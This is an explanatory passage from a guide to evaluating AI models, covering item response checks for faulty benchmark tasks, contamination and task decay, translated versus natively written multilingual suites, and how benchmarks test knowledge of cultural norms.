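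$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and $a_i$ is the task's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises. If $a_i$ is near zero, ability has little effect on the chance of passing, and if it is negative, better models are less likely to pass.

In this invented example, 40 models each attempt four tasks once. The designer ranks the models by their scores on the rest of the suite, divides them into four groups of ten, and gives the groups abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The group columns show how many models passed:

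| Task | Weakest ten | Second-weakest ten | Second-strongest ten | Strongest ten | Pass rate | Discrimination $a$ | Difficulty $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expense report | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 80% | 1.3 | −1.5 |
| Insurance decision | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Merger valuation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Lease summary | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.0 |

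The insurance decision and the lease summary have the same pass rate, but the lease summary has negative discrimination, so the designer should ask an expert to recheck it. The reference answer might, for example, use the rent from the original lease. Stronger models would then lose marks for finding a later amendment.

The discrimination of −0.6 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true value could be close to zero but is very unlikely to be near the other tasks' values. But the designer shouldn't delete the task automatically, because it may measure a real skill at which the models that usually score highest are weak, such as keeping a summary short. Forty models also provide less evidence than 40 unrelated test-takers would, because models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes.

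This check can't detect a wrong reference answer on a task that every model fails, because the models' results don't differ. Humanity's Last Exam began with many questions that every model failed. The check is also hard to apply to expensive suites that only a few models have attempted.

Very hard tasks aren't always the best at separating models. The information a task provides about a model of ability $\theta$ is

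$$I_i(\theta)=a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_i(\theta)\bigr)$$

Among equally discriminating tasks, those that a model has a 50% chance of passing provide the most information about it. Hu and colleagues kept the hardest version of each OccuBench task to make the suite better at telling models apart. But a task that a model has only a 10% chance of passing provides 36% as much information as an equally discriminating one that it passes half the time ((0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36).

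### Faults that appear after release

Contamination means that a model has been exposed to test tasks or answers before or during the test. The tasks may be in its training data, or the model may find the answers online during the test. To reduce the second risk, Phan and colleagues compared models with and without web search. When a model answered a question correctly only with search, they examined the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find.

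Errors in a suite's official answers can help expose contamination. A model that solves the questions itself is less likely to give these wrong answers than one that has seen them. If a model repeatedly gives wrong official answers that no ordinary mistake would produce, it has probably seen the official answers.

Tasks can also break when websites change. In OSWorld, a suite of computer tasks, such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent must have been able to do nearly all of them.

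More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, so they depend on live web access. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham tested the links in the 220 public tasks and found problems in only two. However, a working link doesn't guarantee that the page still contains the information the task needs.

Brand and Burnham found a larger problem with dates. About 5% of the public tasks, or roughly 11, refer to a period that is now past as if it were still in the future. One asks for an analysis of what the energy market will do in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now read what happened, while the professional whose work it is compared with had to make a forecast. They think hindsight probably makes the task easier, though they didn't measure the effect. A designer could prevent this by supplying saved copies of the sources and turning off web search, but the task would no longer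 test how well a model finds sources.

### Private tasks, blocklists, replacements and new versions

Each way of protecting a suite has a cost:

| Measure | Main benefit | Cost to outside scrutiny | Cost to comparison over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private tasks | Developers can't easily train on them | Outsiders can't look for errors | Small while the tasks stay the same |
| Blocklist | Models can't open known pages with answers | Small if the list is public | Adding sites changes the test conditions |
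| Replacement tasks | New tasks haven't leaked yet | Small if designers publish retired tasks | Old and new scores cover different tasks |
| New version | Designers can fix known faults | Small if they publish every change | Earlier models need retesting |

Suites differ in how much they keep private. All 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public, but only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 and 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 are. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam only because its questions were public, so a private suite may contain just as many errors without anyone outside knowing. Privacy also doesn't fully protect tasks from leaking, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the tasks to that developer.

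If a suite has both public and private tasks, evaluators can compare a model's scores on the two sets. Agents' Last Exam had 150 public and 1,017 private tasks at launch. If a model passed 60% of the public tasks and 50% of the private ones, the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points. Assuming the two sets are equally difficult, a 10-point gap would therefore be a warning sign, while a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

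The Remote Labor Index uses a blocklist because some of the freelancers' finished work is online. Brand and Burnham note that archives and other websites may host copies of the blocked pages. A blocklist also can't remove what a model has already learned in training.

Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and replace retired public tasks. Outsiders could eventually check more of the tasks, but a change in the score could come from the new tasks as well as from better models. Phan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the original Humanity's Last Exam and planning a separate version, HLE-Rolling, for corrections and new questions.

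Even a small revision to a benchmark can make new scores incomparable with earlier ones. According to Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated grading programs. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

The safest way to compare scores from two versions of a task suite is to run the same models on both. When the tasks in Agents' Last Exam changed, GPT-6 Astra's score rose more than Claude Opus 5.5's. Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that adding the same number of points to every old score would be unreliable. Designers need to retest several older models of different strengths each time they change the tasks.

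## Translated tasks and tasks written in the original language

To test a model in Estonian, a designer can make a new version of an existing suite by translating it, usually from English, or have Estonian speakers write tasks from local material. *Multilingual European Language Models* (Barth and Rehm, 2025) sorts seven multilingual suites into these two groups. The choice affects what the score measures and how much the suite costs.

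### Three things in one score

A car that accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared for five seconds reaches 10 metres per second. A physics question about its final speed has the same answer in every language, so a good translation tests the same physics as the original. The answer to "At what age may someone buy beer?" depends on the country. It is 21 in the United States and 16 in Germany, so if an American suite were translated into German, a model that gave a German user the right answer would be marked wrong. Adding "in the United States" would fix the question, but it would then test, in German, whether the model knows American law.

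A model's score on tasks in German can depend on its command of German, its general knowledge and its knowledge of Germany. A model that fails a question about German tenancy law may have misread the German, may not understand leases, or may not know the German rule. A suite translated into German mostly doesn't test knowledge of Germany and may test knowledge of another country instead. A suite originally written in German does test it, but a single score still doesn't show which of the three the model lacked.

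### How much of MMLU depends on culture

MMLU's question about the salesman and the buried explosive has the same problem as the beer question, because the answer depends on the legal system. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues had 200 professional and volunteer annotators review 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects for Global-MMLU. At least three people read each question in English and marked whether it required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A question received a tag if at least half of its annotators chose that tag. Questions with any tag count as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally agnostic.

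The annotators found that 792 questions, or 28% of the MMLU sample, were culturally sensitive. Of the sensitive questions about a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those about a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture. In the humanities, 68% of questions were sensitive, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics. The sample has the same number of questions from every subject, so the 28% figure weights subjects equally, and the share of all MMLU questions could be higher or lower.

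Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on each subset and compared the results with the ranking on the whole sample. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones, most by only about one place. Culture is only one possible reason for the difference. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them would resemble the overall ranking anyway. The subsets also cover different subjects, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the agnostic ones from science and mathematics. A model that is good at philosophy and weak at algebra would rise on the sensitive subset regardless of what it knew about the United States.

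### What machine translation does to a question

Translation can introduce errors even into culturally agnostic questions. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) examined EU20, a set of five English suites translated with DeepL into 20 European languages. Some faults were mechanical. In HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, 327 of 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language.

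To find errors of meaning, three AI models marked faulty passages in each translation, and the researchers counted an error if at least two of the three agreed. They rated an error as major if it impaired the meaning:

| Suite | Content | Translations without errors | Share of accuracy errors rated major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | School science | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 66.3% | 81.9% |
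| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 56.7% | 83.4% |
| HellaSwag | Continuations of everyday texts | 19.3% | 87.6% |

Translation quality differed much more between suites than between languages. Longer translations tended to have lower quality, and HellaSwag has the longest texts. A designer with only a few human reviewers should therefore assign them by suite first and then by language.

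The error rates are uncertain, because no large-scale human review confirmed them and AI judges may flag too many errors. Barth and Rehm cite an earlier manual check of EU20 that found error rates of up to 2.3%, but that check looked only at translations with unexpectedly low automatic quality scores, so it would have missed errors in the rest. For Global-MMLU, people edited 36.9% of the machine translations they reviewed, though some edits may have improved only the style. In a multiple-choice question, one badly translated option can create a second right answer or remove the only one.

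### Local examinations

Romanou and colleagues labelled each of INCLUDE's 1,926 local exams, which range from university entrance papers to driving tests, by how much its answers depend on the region. About a third of the questions (34.4%) have answers that don't depend on the region, such as those about physics. Another 18.8% concern local laws and procedures, and 16.4% concern culture or history. The remaining 30.4%, such as those about business, may depend on local practice.

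On a balanced sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 77% of the questions correctly, but it scored 43.2% on Persian professional certification exams and 54.1% on Greek medical licensing questions. Licensing exams may be harder than school exams, so these low scores don't prove that the model lacks local knowledge.

History allows a fairer comparison because many places have exams in both world history and local history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. Its command of the language was the same for both, so gaps in local knowledge are a likely explanation, although the exams may also differ in difficulty.

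Exams from different countries also vary in difficulty, so a score of 70% in Greek and 60% in Persian doesn't show that a model is better in Greek. Even the limit on answer length can affect languages differently. When Romanou and colleagues let GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its score rose by 3.1 points on average but by 17.2 points in Uzbek. In the languages with the largest gains, the model often explained the context first, and the shorter limit cut off its response before it gave an answer.

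### MSQA: short answers from local sources

INCLUDE's questions are multiple-choice, while *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,064 questions with short factual answers. Native speakers wrote them in 11 language groups, including Thai, Korean and Malay, using local encyclopedias, government websites, dictionaries and forums. The questions cover topics from history to social customs. Each question had to have only one correct answer, and that answer had to be unlikely to change. Reviewers checked the answer against the cited source, and other native speakers then checked the question again.

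The score combines the share $C$ of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share $G$ of attempted questions that it answers correctly:

$$F=\frac{2CG}{C+G}$$

A model loses less by declining to answer than by answering wrongly. Among 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. Some models with similar totals had very different strengths. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese, where the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9. Opus 4.7 is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge of China. It gave no definite answer to 38.8% of all questions, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6, so much of the drop may come from declining to answer more often.

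Gemini's lead may also partly reflect how the suite was graded and built. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, including its own, although it only had to check whether they matched a reference. While building the suite, the researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao on the questions, and sent those that the models usually got right to human reviewers, who could revise or replace them. This may have made the suite harder for relatives of those three models than for Gemini. Scores for single languages are also imprecise. With 80 questions, as in Spanish and Portuguese, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

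Chen and colleagues found direct English-language evidence for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions (4.7%). Yet when they translated the questions into English, the score rose from 21.1 to 25.5. Models might access these facts better through English, or they might just process English better.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these explanations with 79 language models and 13 languages. Each model answered two sets of multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. One set contained culturally agnostic questions from Global-MMLU, and the other contained 6,093 local questions from INCLUDE and other native suites.

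The two sets differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability $\theta$ on each set in each language, using an item response model in which every question has a discrimination of 1. They assume that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so its difficulty cancels out when they subtract the English ability from the local-language one. The advantage in access to local knowledge is then

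$$K=(\theta_{\text{local set, local language}}-\theta_{\text{local set, English}})-(\theta_{\text{general set, local language}}-\theta_{\text{general set, English}})$$

In this invented example, all the questions within a set are equally difficult, so each gap is just the difference between the log-odds of the two scores:

| Questions | Score in English | Score in Nepali | Ability gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
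| General | 80% | 65% | −0.767 |
| About Nepal | 60% | 55% | −0.205 |

The model does better in English on both sets, but switching to Nepali lowers its performance much less on questions about Nepal than on general ones. The difference, $K$, is −0.205 − (−0.767) = 0.562 in favour of Nepali. A reader who saw only the second row would miss this and might conclude that English is the better language for testing the model's knowledge of Nepal.

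The real results follow this pattern. On general questions, no model in the main results did better in a local language than in English. The average gap was −0.79, which would lower a 75% chance of a correct answer in English to about 58% in the local language. On local questions, the raw gap favoured Chinese and French on average, but for most other languages it was close to zero or favoured English. After the subtraction, 98% of the combinations of model and language showed an advantage for the local language. The English advantage on general questions was smaller for languages with more text available, but the local knowledge advantage showed no such trend.

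The direction of translation could explain part of this result. The general questions were written in English and the local ones in the local language. Translation errors would therefore lower the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local questions, and both effects would increase $K$. Native speakers helped remove poor English translations of the local questions, but Global-MMLU's general questions in Dutch, Greek, Nepali and Polish are unedited machine translations. The advantage also appears in Chinese and French, where people translated or reviewed the general questions, so translation errors probably don't explain all of the advantage.

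The subtraction also assumes that weak language skill lowers scores equally on both kinds of question. If local questions use simpler language, $K$ will be too high. Still, the method can help explain low scores. A developer whose model does badly on questions about Nepal may gain more by improving its Nepali than by teaching it more facts about the country.

### When a translated suite is good enough

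The most obvious argument for translation is its lower cost. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) points out that the language communities most in need of their own suites are the least likely to have the money to build them. Translation also keeps the questions the same in every language. If a model does worse in Latvian than in Danish on well-translated questions, the gap can't be due to the Latvian questions being harder, as it could be in INCLUDE.

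Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether translated MMLU can replace native suites. They ran 29 models on seven native suites in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and on DeepL translations of MMLU into the same languages. They first compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

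A high tau may only mean that strong models do well on everything. The researchers therefore also fitted the equation

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 r+\beta_3 x$$

where $y$ is a model's score on the native suite, $s$ the logarithm of its parameter count, $r$ its score on a reading test in the same language, and $x$ its score on translated MMLU. They measured how much more of the variation in native scores the equation explains with $x$ than without it. They called the evidence robust only if the effect was statistically significant, held up when they resampled the models, and remained after they left out any one of 17 model families.

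| Native suite | Tau | Shared models in the top five | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish university entrance and health licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 | 0.9% | Marginal |
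| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 3 | 3.5% | Not significant |

Translated MMLU was most informative about the Swedish exams, which consist mainly of medical, mathematical and physics questions that overlap with MMLU's subjects. Nearly all the questions in the Danish tests concern Danish society, and despite a high tau, translated MMLU adds almost nothing to what model size and reading skill already predict about the scores. The weak result on SwedishFacts could be due to its focus on Swedish people and events or to its format, since it is the only one of the seven without answer options.

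The 29 models range from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and models that differ this much are easy to rank. Agreement could be lower among a few close competitors, which are the models most buyers care about comparing.

Four of the five MMLU translations came from EU20, so the high agreement on some suites occurred despite errors in those translations. A mistranslated question tends to be harder for every model, which affects scores more than rankings. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) found the same pattern when comparing human and machine translations of the same questions in 30 languages. Machine translation lowered the average score of all 11 models, but the model rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.97.

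Comparing languages is riskier than comparing models. Hupkes and Bogoychev also had native speakers write 500 questions per language from popular local Wikipedia pages. Replacing these with questions translated from English left the ranking of models unchanged, but moved some models' scores in individual languages by more than 20 points. With 250 questions in each set, chance would rarely produce a difference of even 10 points in a given language. A developer who used the translated questions to decide which languages to improve could therefore pick the wrong ones. Local questions can mislead too. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, possibly because its questions were easier.

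Translated tasks are also a poor way to judge how naturally a model writes. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, warns that tests translated without cultural adaptation may reward unnatural phrasing over the way people use the language.

A designer who wants to test a model for Estonian public services could translate questions on arithmetic and general medicine and have Estonian speakers correct the translations. They could spend the rest of the budget writing new questions in Estonian on the country's benefits, taxes and housing law. Translating the new questions into English would cost little and would help show whether a wrong answer comes from the model's weak Estonian or from a rule it hasn't learned.

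## Testing knowledge of cultural norms and practices

A designer can look up the answer to a question about Estonian housing law, but no document settles what guests should bring to a housewarming in Estonia. People from the same country may answer differently depending on their region, class and age, and several of their answers may be right. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked five people from each place everyday questions, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. On average, only 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer.

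### Whose answers count

Four suites show how differently designers define a culture and handle disagreement:

| Suite | What counts as a culture | Where the answers come from | What happens when people disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEnD | 16 countries and regions, such as West Java | Five local people per question | Short-answer questions accept any of their answers; multiple choice uses the most common one |
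| CulturalBench | 45 countries and regions | Five local people per question | A question stays only if at least four choose the same option |
| NormAd | 75 countries | Etiquette guides in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource | The guides give the dominant norm |
| INDICA | Five regions of India | Five people per region | A region has an answer only if at least four people agree |

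BLEnD uses the same 500 questions everywhere, which makes places easy to compare. For *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), people instead wrote questions from their own experience, and an AI model helped them make the questions harder. Other local people then answered the questions and could choose more than one option. For example, chopsticks and spoons can both be correct answers to a question about everyday utensils in China.

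*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola et al., 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to turn etiquette rules into short stories, which made it possible to cover far more countries. Crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India checked 300 of the stories against the Cultural Atlas. These checks show that the stories match the Atlas, but not that people in a country such as Egypt behave as it describes. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas leaves out variation within countries.

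INDICA measures some of that variation. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people in India 611 questions about everyday life. Respondents in all five regions reached a clear answer on 132 questions, and the answers matched across regions on 52 of these (39.4%). For instance, the usual gift for new parents was bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. The matching rule was strict, since "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers.

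When the question named a region, eight models gave fully correct answers only 13.4% to 20.9% of the time, but most of their other answers were partly right. In a sample of 100 partly right answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 had only one fault, which was saying too much, so the low scores don't simply show ignorance of regional customs.

On 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region, every model favoured answers from Central and North India. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that Hindi text and Bollywood films dominate what models learn about India. They assume an unbiased model would choose answers from each of the five regions equally often. This is debatable because the regions differ in population, so a model that gave the most common answer nationally would favour the larger ones.

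### Scoring a 60–40 split

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people in one country asks what guests usually bring to the parents of a new baby. 60% say clothes and 40% say money. A tester then asks three models the same question 100 times each. One way to compare a model's answers with the whole distribution is

$$M = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's replies that give it. The scoring rules produce very different results:

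| Model's replies | Single key (clothes) | Majority rule (80% must agree) | Any answer people gave | Match to the distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always clothes | 100% | No score | 100% | 60% |
| Clothes 60 times, money 40 times | 60% | No score | 100% | 100% |
| Always money | 0% | No score | 100% | 40% |

Matching the distribution of survey answers makes sense for a model that simulates respondents, but less sense for one that gives advice. A guest who asks what gift to bring isn't helped by an answer picked at random, even if the model's answers across many guests match the survey. The most helpful reply is that most people bring clothes but many give money, and a rubric can reward a reply for mentioning both.

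The majority rule makes scoring more reliable by removing contested questions. It cut CulturalBench from over 3,000 questions to 1,696. Some of the dropped questions were probably badly written, but others may have been good questions about customs on which people differ.

Five people are also too few to measure a split like this. If 60% of the population would say clothes and the rest would say money, there is a 33.7% chance that at least four of five people say clothes and an 8.7% chance that at least four say money. Otherwise, neither answer reaches the threshold. Two regions with the same 60–40 split would therefore get different official answers about a third of the time when both have one. Some of the regional differences in INDICA could be due to chance, but others are surely real, such as people naming the bull-taming sport Jallikattu as the harvest festival game in the South and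 kite flying in Central India.

### What NormAd's neutral label measured

In one NormAd story, Alice passes Mark a plate of food with her right hand. The model must answer yes, no or neither when asked whether this is socially acceptable. The story comes with a specific rule, a country plus a broad value such as respect for others, or only a country. Rao and colleagues found that models did especially badly on stories labelled "neutral", even when given the rule, and suggested that the models were overconfident.

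Singh, Pathak and colleagues offered another explanation in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (November 2026). In these items, "neutral" means that the rule doesn't apply to the story, because Rao and colleagues created them by pairing a story with a rule from a different group of cultures. The prompt didn't explain this, and "neutral" sounds like a label for behaviour that is neither polite nor rude.

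In one neutral item, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule is to dress neatly, which has nothing to do with the story, so the correct answer is "neither". The country-only version gives the model the story and the word "Peru", although the story came from Austria, and omits the rule. Without the rule, the model can't determine that it is irrelevant, and it gets no credit for answering that Maria behaved acceptably.

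The answer to a NormAd question combines two decisions: whether the rule applies, and whether the action follows it. Singh and colleagues tested these decisions with separate questions on five small open models and two stronger ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They scored each decision with Youden's $J$, which adds the shares of the two kinds of item that a model classifies correctly and subtracts 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. These are averages for the seven models:

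| Measure | Rule shown | Country and value shown | Only country shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the original question | 78.4% | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Share of neutral stories answered correctly | 47.0% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Whether the rule applies ($J$) | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Whether the action follows it ($J$) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

When given only the country, models could still judge many actions, but their accuracy in deciding whether a norm applied was close to chance. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% in the country-only version, with about 94% of the stories labelled yes or no correct and none of the 797 neutral ones.

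Singh and colleagues then told models to answer "neither" if the rule didn't apply. This raised accuracy on neutral stories by 33 percentage points when the prompt showed the rule, but by only 12 when it showed just a country. Accuracy on the other stories fell by 13 and 6 points, respectively. Part of the gain came from encouraging models to use the option, because a clause that encouraged "neither" without defining it also raised accuracy on neutral stories from 47% to 66% when the rule was visible. With four answer options and only a country shown, models got 69% of neutral stories right, but they also called the norm irrelevant in 59% of the other stories.

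Asking about the two decisions separately worked well for the two stronger models, but the small models still confused the decisions. When shown the rule, the small models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call it irrelevant if a character broke it than if the character followed it, although it was equally relevant in both cases. Requiring Gemma 4B to write down its reasons first reduced its gap from 56 points to 15.

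Nobody has tested people on the country-only version, so it is unclear how much missing cultural knowledge also lowers the models' scores. In a small study by Rao and colleagues, which used only 36 stories, students from India, China and South Korea got 91.6% right when they saw a country and a value. The original release also paired neutral stories with different countries than the corrected release did. Even so, the country-only neutral score is poor evidence of what a model knows about a culture, because the prompt leaves out the information that defines the label. More careful labelling would not have fixed this failure of construct validity. Singh and colleagues recommend separate scores for the two decisions.

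### CAB-Igbo: recognising an answer and explaining it

CAB-Igbo has 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., October 2026) compared multiple-choice answers with explanations of two to four sentences. An Igbo-speaking linguist graded the explanations for 59 questions, which models had answered in three combinations of English and Igbo.

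On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. None of the other six models gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. Most models' explanations were just as inaccurate in English, so weak Igbo doesn't account for the poor explanations.

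The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. In a question about a proverb on sharing within the family, one wrong option recommends strictly equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A test-taker could reject that option because it sounds extreme, without knowing the proverb.

The human grades are also uncertain because they came from one linguist, whose main verdict on 93% of the English explanations was that the model had made things up. A second linguist might have been more generous. The models were also well behind those available in October 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the large gap is a good reason not to treat multiple-choice scores as evidence that a model can explain a custom.

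Uzor and colleagues also tried using Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the other models. Its grades agreed closely with the linguist's on language quality (weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (kappa below 0.12). A developer who used only the automated grades could mistake fluent Igbo for knowledge of Igbo customs.

### The effect of prompts and answer formats

CulturalBench has an easy version with multiple-choice questions and a hard version in which the model must judge each of the four options true or false. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one. Chiu and colleagues argue that multiple choice lets models guess. They found that choosing the option most closely associated with the country's name, without reading the question, gives 40% accuracy.

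But the hard version gives credit only if all four judgements are correct, and this stricter scoring alone could explain the drop. A model that got each judgement right 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 61%. Models do seem to be weaker on questions with several right answers, averaging 20.9% on them compared with 49.6% on questions with one.

Changing the question format doesn't always change the comparison between cultures. In BLEnD, models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on short-answer ones, but the ranking of countries and regions was very similar in both formats, with a correlation of 0.93.

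Tests of a model's values may be less stable than tests of what it knows. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that compare a model's answers with the values of different cultures. They tested whether the results stay stable when the survey design changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's perspective. They found significant limitations, and Singh and colleagues summarise the results as showing that small changes to the prompt, or to how the model generates its answer, can outweigh real differences between cultures.

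CAB-Igbo shows a similar problem on a small scale. LLaMA 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points when prompted to answer as a particular kind of Igbo person, such as a professor or a widow. All ten roles helped, and the choice of role mattered less than having one. Designers should therefore run each question with several wordings, because a five-point gap between two cultures is weak evidence of a real difference if rewording a question changes a model's score by eight points.

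### The anthropologists' objection

Anthropologists tend to see culture as something people practise, argue about and change, rather than as a list of facts about a country. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, reviewed 20 suites from this perspective and identified six common faults:

- relying on online sources that overrepresent Western, urban users
- treating countries as cultures
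- treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole group
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
- assuming that people within a culture agree
- removing the context in which people apply a norm

The fifth point is a serious problem for majority rules, which treat disagreement as noise even though it may be the most important fact about a custom. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording disputes and the reasons for them, and having social scientists help lead the work from the start. They accept that nationality can be useful as one layer of identity among several.

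Their classification is sometimes inconsistent. They fault BLEnD for treating nations as cultures, even though it includes regions such as Assam and West Java, but they don't fault NormAd, which sorts all its stories by country. They also didn't test any models, so it is unclear how much a richer idea of culture would change the rankings. But the broader concern is well supported. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a review of 105 suites that found a heavy focus on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

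### Local experts and professional customs

Local authors can write tasks that an outsider wouldn't think of. In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, which has 2,278 questions in 12 languages. Gupta's *OpenAI launches IndQA* reports that 261 experts in India contributed. OpenAI thought existing multilingual tests were either too easy for current models or too focused on translation and multiple choice, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*.

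The experts wrote grading criteria and an ideal answer for each question, and other experts reviewed them. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* explains that the company kept only questions that most of the models it tried failed. As with other suites that keep only difficult tasks, a model's score therefore doesn't show how well it would answer the full range of questions Indian users might ask. Experts may also know different things from ordinary people. For example, a food historian can explain where a dish came from but may not know how most families cook it now.

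In professional work, written rules and local customs can both matter. Suppose a lawyer in London asks a model to draft a letter to a supplier in Osaka about a late delivery. The contract specifies which country's law applies, and that law determines what the client can demand. Business custom determines whether the letter should begin with a formal demand or propose a meeting, and experienced Japanese lawyers might disagree about which is appropriate.

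A professional rubric like PRBench's could cover the legal points. It should score the choice of law separately from its application, for the same reason that NormAd needs two scores. A model that correctly applies English law to a contract governed by Japanese law makes a different mistake from one that chooses Japanese law but misreads it. The suite could assess the letter's tone by reporting how many lawyers on a panel from both countries would send it.

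### Local authorship, scale and comparability

Some shared questions don't fit every place. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. CAB-Igbo has no such questions, but its results can't be compared directly with results for other peoples. A designer could use a small set of shared questions that local people have confirmed make sense, and a larger set that local authors write for each place.

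For a fixed number of answers, asking more questions means having fewer people answer each one. INDICA put 611 questions to five people in each of five regions, collecting 15,275 answers. With almost the same number of answers, it could have put 30 questions to 100 people in each region. The margin of error on a 60–40 split would have been about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell a contested custom from a nearly universal one, but 30 questions cover very little of everyday life. The wider set of questions is better for finding subjects on which a model is weak, while larger panels better support claims about how customs differ between regions.

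## Running the models and comparing them with people

On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both pass 43.4% of the public tasks in the current version of Agents' Last Exam. Kimi ran for 61 hours in the Kimi Code harness and wrote 8.5 million tokens, while Opus ran for 177 hours in Claude Code and wrote 21.5 million. A score reflects the model together with its harness, tools, effort setting and budget, and changing any of these can raise or lower it.

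### How much a better setup helps

The GDPval prompt that removed the black squares from GPT-5's PDFs also improved its slides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 checked images of its pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and that 64% of its PowerPoint files had severe formatting errors, down from 86%. GPT-5 could apparently already detect many of these errors but rarely checked for them. The researchers also had it choose the best of four attempts, so some of its 5-point gain in win rate may come from the extra computation.

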